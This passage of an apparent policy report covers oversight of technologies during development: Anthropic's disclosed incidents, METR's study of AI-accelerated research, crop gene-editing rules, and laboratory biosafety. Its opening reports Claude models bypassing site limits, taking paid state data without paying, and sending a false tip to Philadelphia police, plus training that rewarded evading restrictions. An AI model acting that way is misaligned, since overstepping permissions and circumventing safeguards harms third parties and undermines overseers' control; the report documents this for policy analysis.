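On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further, less serious cases, some on government websites, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In most, a model had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did not harm the investigation. The model sent it on July 18, but Anthropic did not discover it until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

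In one of the October cases, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 in the ordinary way inside the company when the model got data from a state agency's website without paying the fee. Most of the other evidence comes from tests, so the public knows much less about how models behave in daily internal use. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the police tip, so passing a release check had not made it safe for every later experiment.

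Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. OpenAI also tightened its controls after the July intrusion and accepted that this would slow its research. Both companies could have taken these precautions before the incidents, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped.

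### Choices that are costly to reverse

Some harms begin with a design decision that seems minor at the time. An AI developer's choices of training data and rewards affect the finished model in ways that are hard to trace. Anthropic searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is now removing or fixing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

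Developers can partly undo such choices in the next model. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Still, the drop suggests the effects of a bad training choice need not be permanent, although the faulty model may do real work in the meantime.

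Reversal becomes harder if that work includes building the next model. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Its main estimate was that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. On Anthropic's own index of test scores the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

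METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it had little confidence in the exact share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, so the study did not find recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, in which AI systems build their successors without people. But if the estimate is right, six months of internal use now brings about as much progress as a year did before, and twice as much would change between annual safety reviews.

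The estimate has several weaknesses. According to Infobae, METR itself noted that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence. Helping individuals work faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

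A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the analysis. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and argued that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

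Other commentators thought METR had been too slow to see the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the result should have surprised nobody. But he conceded that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The clearest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so a regulator who waited for releases would have learned about the acceleration late. KSL also reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

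### Why wide use still matters

The main counterargument is that most harm from technology has come from wide use. Cars kill more than a million people a year, nearly all on ordinary roads rather than test tracks. Cigarettes and leaded petrol did their damage over decades because so many people used them. By comparison, the escapes in Birmingham and Beijing killed two people, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any injuries from the 2026 incidents. A regulator with a small staff might reasonably spend most of its time on products that millions of people use.

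Regulating finished products makes sense where harm grows with the number of users. Examples include fraud by ordinary customers, rare defects that appear only after millions of uses, and a technology's gradual effects on jobs or schools. Tests inside a company will miss many of these problems, some of which become visible only after release, so regulators need to monitor products on the market as well as test them beforehand.

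The reply is much weaker where a single copy or infection is enough to cause great harm. A thief with a model's weights could do such harm even if the developer had no customers. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to the old samples that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though nobody has proved it. Cars cannot spread this way, so their safety record is weak evidence about the risk from an engineered virus.

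The comparison also depends on what people have been able to count. Governments publish road death figures every year, but the public knows about Anthropic's break-ins only because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found.

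## Should rules for engineered organisms depend on the technique or the trait?

The longest-running dispute over process and product triggers concerns genetically modified crops. Crop rules can depend on the breeder's technique (a process trigger) or the plant's traits (a product trigger), but this choice does not determine how strictly regulators supervise laboratories. The EU, for example, has a separate directive on the contained use of engineered microbes, and biosafety review of research is separate from both. Someone can therefore consistently think that Europe regulates gene-edited wheat too strictly and laboratories that edit viruses too loosely.

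### Three ways to bring a plant under the rules

In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided the work among the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA, which were to use existing laws. People usually call this approach product-based, since those laws concern foods, pesticides and plant pests, not genetic engineering. But USDA needed a legal basis for reviewing engineered plants, so it used its authority over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants. Its 1987 regulations covered an engineered plant if a pest had supplied some of the new DNA or had carried it into the plant.

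At the time that meant most engineered plants, because developers commonly used *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into them. Many still use a strain that can no longer cause disease. A law firm's briefing, Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), gives the example of insect-resistant corn that falls under USDA's rules because this bacterium delivered the new gene, although neither the corn nor the organism the gene came from is a plant pest.

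The EU's rules explicitly depend on the technique. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material someone has altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination", and its annexes list which techniques count and which are exempt. The developer of a GMO must assess its risks to health and the environment and get official consent before a field trial, and again before selling it. However, the technique determines only whether the Directive applies. Officials then assess each plant individually, and they allow less containment and larger releases only if the evidence from earlier steps supports it.

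Canada's rules for plants depend on the trait, regardless of how the breeder produced it. Since the 1990s, officials there have reviewed "plants with novel traits", meaning plants with a trait that is new to the species in Canada and could harm the environment. In 1995, for instance, they reviewed both a herbicide-tolerant canola that a company had produced by chemical mutation and canola containing foreign genes.

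### One plant, made three ways

Suppose three companies each develop oilseed rape (called canola in Canada) that survives a herbicide which kills ordinary rape. The first company treats seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations, sprays the seedlings with the herbicide, and breeds from the survivors. Breeders generally consider this method conventional. The second company uses gene editing to change a single letter of DNA in one of the plant's own genes. The third inserts a gene from a bacterium.

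The first two plants may have exactly the same mutation. Farmers would spray all three with the same herbicide, and weeds in all three fields could become resistant to it. The table shows which special rules each plant would face if tolerance to this herbicide were new to the crop. Ordinary seed and food laws would also apply, and the herbicide would need its own approval.

| How the company made the plant | EU, until July 2028 | EU, from 17 July 2028 | US, December 2026 | Canada |
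|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutation | Exempt, though member states may add their own rules | No change | Outside USDA's rules on engineered organisms | Safety review |
| Gene editing | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation, because of the trait | Depends on whether the company used a plant pest | Safety review |
| Foreign gene | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Covered if the company used a plant pest, as is common | Safety review |

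Only Canada treats the three plants alike. In the US, whether the second and third plants are regulated depends on how the company got its DNA or editing tools into the cell, and a company that uses no plant pests can often stay outside the rules.

A company whose plant is covered can petition USDA to release it, and must include field-test reports and any unfavourable information it knows of. Bayer filed a petition for a cotton that tolerates five types of herbicide, according to National Law Review's *APHIS Begins Comment Period on Petitions to Deregulate Herbicide-Resistant Cottons* (2026). USDA's draft assessment, published in September, concluded that the cotton was unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than ordinary cotton. That may well be right, but USDA regulates the plant because of a bacterium and assesses it for plant pest risk, which doesn't cover the best-known danger of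 such crops, that weeds become resistant and farmers spray more. If any agency addresses that danger, it is the EPA, when it decides how farmers may use the herbicide.

### Europe: the 2018 ruling and the 2026 regulation

The EU's treatment of gene editing goes back to a dispute over herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. A French farmers' union and eight associations asked their government to ban rape varieties produced by mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018) sets out both sides' arguments. The campaigners said the tolerance could spread to weeds, farmers would then use more herbicide, and the newer techniques might cause unintended mutations elsewhere in the plant. The government replied that the alleged risks came from how farmers grew the crop, and that mutations made by gene editing resembled spontaneous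 ones.

Legislators wrote the Directive's exemption for mutagenesis in 2001, before modern gene editing existed, so the French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether it covered the newer methods. In July 2018 the Court ruled that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs and that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of safe use. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full authorisation. According to the law firm Bristows, the Court reasoned that a wider exemption would disregard what the legislators had intended. The older methods stayed exempt, but member states may regulate those too, according to the Court's press release *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018).

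Many plant scientists thought this was backwards. EU Law Analysis (2018) explains that the exempt methods use radiation or chemicals to force rapid mutation, and that the international register of the resulting plants was called the "Mutant Variety Database". Gene editing, by contrast, changes DNA at a chosen place. However, breeders had used the older methods for decades without any identified harm, and the French court worried that the new ones let developers make genetic changes far faster than they would occur naturally or by chance.

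The ruling was also hard to enforce. EU laboratories advised in 2023 that no test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a conventionally bred one with identical DNA. An inspector who suspects that a shipment contains unauthorised edited seed may have only the supplier's paperwork as evidence.

The European Parliament and Council changed the law in June 2026 with their *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that the existing GMO rules cover edited plants until then. The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis and by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. All edited microbes, fungi and animals also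 stay under it, because legislators thought scientists knew less about them.

The regulation divides the new plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In targeted mutagenesis, each change may replace or insert no more than 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. A plant may have at most three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and 20 in total for each basic set of chromosomes. Officials check that the plant qualifies before any field trial or sale in the EU. The plant is then exempt from GMO law, although suppliers must label the seed "NGT-1" and organic farmers may not use it. All other new plants go into category 2 and need authorisation as GMOs. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that national governments can also restrict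 or ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

The edited oilseed rape has only one changed DNA letter, well within the limits for category 1, but it would go into category 2. At Parliament's request, the law excludes from category 1 any plant whose developer meant to make it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. The European Parliament and Council explained that growing herbicide-tolerant crops badly can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". That reasoning supports treating the edited rape and the chemically mutated rape alike, but the exclusion covers only plants made with the new techniques, so the chemically mutated rape remains exempt even though it has the same mutation.

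### The United States: a rule that lasted four years

USDA began to reconsider its 1987 approach in 2004. It proposed new regulations in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In 2017 it withdrew a second proposal, less than a year after publishing it. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) describes the version that became law in May 2020, the SECURE rule, as focusing more on the organism's properties and less on how the developer had made it.

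The rule exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced, which would probably have included the edited oilseed rape. It also exempted combinations of plant, trait and biological mechanism that USDA had already found to pose no plant pest risk. By late 2024, at least 99 new engineered plants had received exemptions.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) identifies two main failures. The first concerns noxious weeds, a legal category that includes plants harmful to the environment or public health as well as to crops. USDA had argued in 2008 and 2017 that it should check engineered plants for this danger, and its inspector general had twice recommended doing so. USDA left the check out of the 2020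 rule without addressing those concerns.

The second failure was in the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. USDA relied on a 1989 report by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, which had found the risks of conventionally bred plants manageable. USDA did not mention that a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report had rejected the assumption that all such plants have acceptable risks.

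Donato found that USDA had explained itself badly, not that the law forbids it to regulate by trait, so USDA could adopt a similar rule again if it gave better reasons. He rejected the claim that the statute required USDA to include noxious weeds. He also rejected the challenge to the exemption for familiar traits, because USDA had acknowledged the contrary evidence and used 30 years of its own assessments to explain why it disagreed.

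APHIS, the USDA agency that runs the system, announced that permits and exemption letters issued under the rule before the decision remained valid (APHIS, 2024). A plant whose exemption USDA confirmed in November 2024 is therefore still exempt, while an almost identical plant developed a month later had to go through the older process.

That older process still applied in late November 2026, according to Duane Morris. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) had noted in March that USDA was considering what to do next. In May, USDA asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones or regulate both under its general rules on plant pests. The second option would be a bigger change than the 2020 rule, because USDA would regulate an engineered plant only if it could plausibly be a pest.

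### Which trigger is better?

The best argument for a trait trigger is that a plant's effects depend on the plant itself, not the technique used to make it. Two plants with the same DNA pose the same risks if farmers grow them in the same way. A regulator that treats them differently is probably either making a company pay for unnecessary tests or failing to scrutinize a risky plant.

Committees of the US National Academies have broadly agreed for decades that rules should depend on the trait. A 2002 report found that genetic engineering itself "presents no new categories of risk compared to conventional breeding". A 2016 report recommended that regulators decide how much testing to require based on a plant's new characteristics and possible hazards, not on the technique. USDA also says it has found no distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microbes in decades of assessments. USDA's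 evidence is useful, but it covers only plant pest risk and only organisms that developers chose to bring to a regulator. It is less informative about more ambitious designs that nobody has yet tried to sell.

The 2002 report also contains the best argument for regulating by technique. The court order quotes its conclusion that genetic engineering is "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger", because there was no scientific basis for excusing any engineered crop from an initial look. This is consistent with the finding about risk, since a technique can be a good reason to examine a plant without being evidence that the plant is dangerous.

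This argument is strongest when a technique is new, because developers can make changes they could not make before, nobody has a long record to consult, and a plant that spreads may be impossible to recall. It weakens as the record grows, so a process trigger needs a way to exempt techniques that have become familiar. The EU's law exempted old techniques but had no good way to add new ones to the exemption, and legislators took almost eight years after the 2018 ruling to provide one for plants.

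Technique triggers also have a practical advantage. A breeder knows from the first day which technique it is using, but may have to grow several generations of the plant to learn its traits. A trait trigger also requires someone to decide which traits count as new. In Canada the developer makes that judgement first, and a developer who gets it wrong may skip a legally required review.

Traceability is a more awkward argument because tests cannot always reveal how someone made a plant. Anyone who wants to know later must rely on records that the developer kept from the start. That is a reason to require records, but a dishonest developer can evade a process rule by falsifying them.

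Finally, some people care how their food was bred even if it is safe. Organic farmers have rules about it, and under Directive 2001/18 governments may take ethical objections into account. A democracy is entitled to respect these preferences, but they justify labels and separate supply chains much better than they justify expensive safety tests, because no test result would satisfy someone who objects to the technique itself.

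Jennifer Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the choice between process and product is false because real systems mix the two. The three systems here support that view. The American approach is known as product-based, yet how a plant is regulated can depend on whether its developer used a particular bacterium. European officials assess the individual risks of each plant their rules cover, even though the European approach is known as process-based. Canada comes closest to regulating by trait alone, but its health department's 2022 guidance on novel foods still treats the presence of foreign DNA as one reason for a review.

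The new EU regulation mixes technique-based and trait-based rules most thoroughly. It is only partly the switch from judging the process to judging the final plant that news reports described. Officials first ask whether the developer used one of the named techniques, then whether the genetic change is small enough to have come from ordinary breeding, and then whether the plant has one of two unwelcome traits. These checks are complicated, but they let most simple cases through quickly.

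### What this means for computation thresholds in AI law

The most useful lesson from crops for AI laws that use training computation as a trigger is that a process trigger can stop working. In 1987 the use of a plant pest was a convenient way to identify engineered plants. Then developers found other ways to deliver genes, and USDA warned in 2017 that potentially harmful plants could "entirely escape regulation". It has still not managed to replace the trigger. Computation thresholds could also stop working as post-training becomes more important and developers train models cheaply on a stronger model's outputs. Laws that use these thresholds therefore need a quick way to change them. Under the EU's new plant law, for example, the Commission can adjust the limits for category 1 without a new act of Parliament if it publishes the scientific evidence for doing so.

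The main objection to process triggers for crops applies less easily to AI, because it depends on pairs of plants that are identical except for how they were made. AI models trained with very different amounts of computation are rarely close to identical, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. Knowing that a plant was modified using a disarmed bacterium, however, is almost no help in predicting how it will behave in a field.

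A trait trigger would also be harder to apply to AI. Spraying a rape plant with a herbicide shows whether the plant tolerates it. Tests of AI models are less reliable, and developers can run them only once the model exists. But they can estimate a training run's computation before it starts, which is a considerable advantage if the aim is to oversee development.

The 2002 report's position on engineered crops suits AI well. A large training run is a good reason for officials to examine a model, but it isn't enough on its own to determine what they should require of its developer. The good safety record of engineered crops is not evidence that AI is safe or unsafe, since nobody has shown that the two technologies fail in similar ways.

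## How is hazardous biological research overseen?

Many biologists need approval before they start work on a dangerous or genetically modified microbe, even if they never intend to sell anything. In the United States, a committee at the researcher's own institution usually decides whether to approve the work. This system is one of the longest-running attempts to supervise a technology during development, but it has large gaps. American rules mostly apply to laboratories that receive public money, and rules based on lists of known pathogens don't cover organisms that haven't been listed.

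### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

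About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, but that a few should wait. For riskier work, they wanted both physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

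The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the resulting system was designed to prevent accidents. Governments later had to add separate rules for research that someone might misuse.

The guidelines also have a process trigger, since they cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They don't cover growing an unmodified virus from a patient, even though that virus may be far more dangerous than a modified gut bacterium.

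### A review, step by step

Suppose a university virologist wants to give a dengue virus a gene that makes infected cells glow, and then study how the virus spreads within mice. The guidelines that NIH (2024) makes a condition of its funding require her to assess the risk and get approval before she puts the gene into the virus.

She starts with the virus's risk group. The guidelines sort microbes into four groups, from those that don't cause disease in healthy adults (group 1) to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment (group 4). Dengue is in group 2. The risk group is only a starting point, so she then considers what she will do with the virus. Containment has four levels, each combining working practices, safety equipment and building design. NIH accepts level 2 for growing dengue virus in cells but recommends a higher level for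 infecting animals, so she proposes level 3 for the mice.

Her proposal goes to the institutional biosafety committee, which must have at least five members, including two who represent the local community and have no other tie to the university. Members may not review projects they work on or have a financial stake in. The committee independently assesses the containment level and checks the facilities and the staff's training. She can't begin until the committee approves the proposal.

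Some experiments also need permission from NIH, such as giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if the change could make a disease harder to control. NIH must first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment. Researchers can start some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee, and others are exempt.

Supervision continues after approval. Because the virologist is working at level 3, the university must have a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratory periodically. If she later wants to swap in genes from another virus, she has to go back to the committee first. If someone may have been exposed to the virus in the level 3 laboratory, the university must tell NIH immediately.

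This oversight tracks a changing project much better than a single test of a finished product could. But the committee gets most of its information from the researcher, and most of its members may work for the institution seeking the grant. The guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process".

In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. Approvals would last no more than three years. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and post committee minutes and incident reports online. According to NIH's comparison of the two systems (2026), a single committee member could approve some lower-risk work, whereas the current rules forbid approval by one member. Genetically modified plants would no longer be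 covered.

The draft treats near-misses differently from incidents. Institutions could report near-misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH would not use the reports to punish anyone unless a microbe had escaped into the environment or infected a worker. This is a sensible compromise, because a laboratory that expects punishment for a near-miss has a reason not to report it. Public comment closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

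### Funding conditions, pathogen lists and general laws

The American committees get their authority from public funding. An institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the guidelines in all such research, regardless of who funds it. If the institution breaks them, NIH can cut off funding or require NIH approval for future projects. Companies that take no NIH money can follow the guidelines voluntarily, and a few places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, require them to by local law. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, and there is no overarching federal law on laboratory safety.

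The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the anthrax letters. It regulates who may possess, use or transfer pathogens and toxins on an official list, and it applies to private companies as well as universities. It oversaw 276 registered laboratories, according to testimony to a congressional subcommittee in 2017. Violations carry legal penalties, but the rules cover only what is on the list. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on it, although in 2021 officials added certain hybrids of that virus with the earlier SARS virus.

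The EU's 2009 directive on contained use applies to anyone who works with genetically modified microbes, regardless of funding. The user assesses the work and assigns it to one of four classes. A laboratory must notify the national authority before it first uses its premises for such work, and it needs the authority's consent before any work in the two highest classes. Governments must organise inspections. The directive doesn't cover unmodified pathogens, which come under a separate law on workers' safety.

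The table applies these three sets of rules to four laboratories.

| Laboratory | NIH guidelines | US select-agent rules | EU directive, if the laboratory were in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with NIH grants for such work, modifying an unlisted virus | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Company without NIH money, modifying the same virus | Voluntary | Not covered | Covered |
| The same company, storing unmodified anthrax bacteria | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, but worker-safety law applies |
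| The same company, growing an unmodified, unlisted virus | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, but worker-safety law applies |

The last kind of laboratory can operate almost unnoticed by American officials. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that the city thought was empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Federal officials saw no evidence on the labels of anything on the select-agent list, and a congressional committee later criticised them for declining to test the samples.

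### Dual-use research and the 2026 policy

Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but someone could use its results to cause harm. A biosafety committee might approve such a project because the laboratory is secure, without asking whether anyone should do the experiment or publish the results. These questions became a public controversy in 2011, when two research groups made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The US government introduced a dual-use policy in 2012, added to it in 2014 and 2017, and combined the rules in a new policy in 2024.

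The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives a microbe new or stronger harmful abilities. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

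The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy puts work that could lead to one of these outcomes in a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body must review each project in this category, and agencies may fund it only if the body finds that the ban doesn't cover it.

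Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category before they apply for money. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at their institution helps them analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan for preventing dangerous results, and the independent body is supposed to make a recommendation within 90 days. The institution reviews a funded project at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research, the researcher has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years for violations.

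A researcher who wants a grant has a reason to declare the work harmless. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year to discourage false ones.

The government describes the policy as a change from list-based to risk-based rules. This closes one gap, because the ban can apply to organisms that aren't on a list, but it also makes the rules harder to follow. The policy gives no numerical thresholds for risk. If experts estimate that an experiment has a 3% chance of making a virus spread more easily, it is unclear whether that is a "substantial risk", which would rule out funding, or a "non-trivial likelihood", which would require review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording could make the rules less clear.

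Other critics object to the ban itself. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts warned that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy allows work on essential medical products, but a cautious university may avoid even permitted research if it is close to what the policy bans.

Private laboratories are the largest gap. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. Institutions that receive federal money must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it annually. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that a working group will explore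 rules for privately funded work. For now, a private company may be free to do an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund, provided it doesn't involve a listed pathogen or break some other law.

In early December 2026 the change was still incomplete. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another part gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and review bodies are in place.

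### What audits have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly found weaknesses in these systems. Its 2017 audit of the select-agent programme found safety lapses and a lack of independent oversight, as The Scientist reported. The two agencies that ran the programme also ran some of the laboratories it was supposed to oversee.

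GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) examined how the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, reviewed proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens, and concluded that this oversight needed improvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* compared GAO's audit with a draft report by the government's biosecurity advisers. Together, the audit and the draft report called for clearer criteria for which projects need review, more openness about the reviews, and oversight of privately funded work.

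In a later audit, GAO still found the department too secretive. GAO reviewed the department's procedures and literature from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO recommended that the department publish more about how it judges and reduces risks.

These audits are better evidence about procedures than about safety, because they don't show how many dangerous experiments the reviews prevented or how many useful ones they delayed. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compares American guidance with that of other G20 members, but a country's laboratories may not follow its guidance, even if the guidance is excellent.

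A 2006 case at Texas A&M University suggests why openness matters. A researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from an experiment with a listed pathogen (a "select agent"). The law required the university to report the infection, but it didn't. Officials learned of it in 2007, after a watchdog group asked for the university's records, and suspended the university's select-agent research. The university later paid a $1 million penalty.

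### AI tools that design proteins and genomes

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from data such as DNA sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported using such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people and may help doctors treat bacterial infections, but a similar method could in principle help someone design a harmful virus.

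Laboratory rules generally don't apply until after the design stage. Under the guidelines, research begins when someone introduces the DNA or RNA into an organism, cell or virus, so a biosafety committee has nothing to approve while the design exists only on a computer. The select-agent rules and the EU directive also apply to physical material. The July 2026 policy applies when a researcher proposes to make a dangerous organism that a computer designed, but it exempts purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

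There is a good case for this exemption. A computer file cannot infect anyone, most protein design is harmless, and a user still has to obtain DNA and do difficult laboratory work. Screening DNA orders may catch some dangerous designs. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes information that could itself be dangerous. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, laboratories that take no federal money can use the model too.

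AI laws also tend to miss these tools, because legislators wrote them for general-purpose models and set computation thresholds to match. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common estimate of training computation multiplies these two figures and then multiplies the result by six:

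6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about 2% of California's 10²⁶ threshold. A specialised model can be very good at biology with much less computation because it doesn't also have to learn law, poetry and programming.

A lower compute threshold would cover more biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a low threshold is a poor guide to biological danger, because a small model trained on human viruses may be riskier than a large one trained on crop proteins. Because of the risk from viral data, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals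 and plants from its training data. But the model is free to download, so someone else could train it further on the missing data.

NIH's draft policy would at least strengthen checks when a design reaches the laboratory. It defines novel agents to include organisms made with the help of AI, and NIH would have to set the containment level for any that existing guidance doesn't cover. Under the draft, reviewers would consider where each piece of DNA came from, what it does, and how the pieces might interact, which will be difficult if an AI model generated a sequence that doesn't closely resemble anything in nature.

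### Mirror life

Scientists have also called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody knows how to make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life mostly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that parts of the immune system recognise molecules by their shape and often fail to recognise mirror versions, so the bacterium might cause infections that the body could not fight.

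In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published this warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously considered creating mirror organisms a worthwhile long-term goal. The group estimated that developing the ability to make one would take at least a decade and require large investments.

The main scientific uncertainty is whether a mirror bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, which nobody can test directly without first building one. It would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients in nature. Based on established biology and experiments with existing organisms and molecules, the scientists argued that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive.

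The case for waiting is unusually strong, even though the evidence is indirect. An escape of mirror organisms might be impossible to reverse, and a ban would do little harm today because no industry or patient depends on them. Scientists recommended that nobody build them, whereas those at Asilomar had proposed containment so that most of the paused work could resume.

Deciding which earlier steps to restrict is harder. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, could produce such drugs more easily, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, though scientists widely agree that nobody should create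 it.

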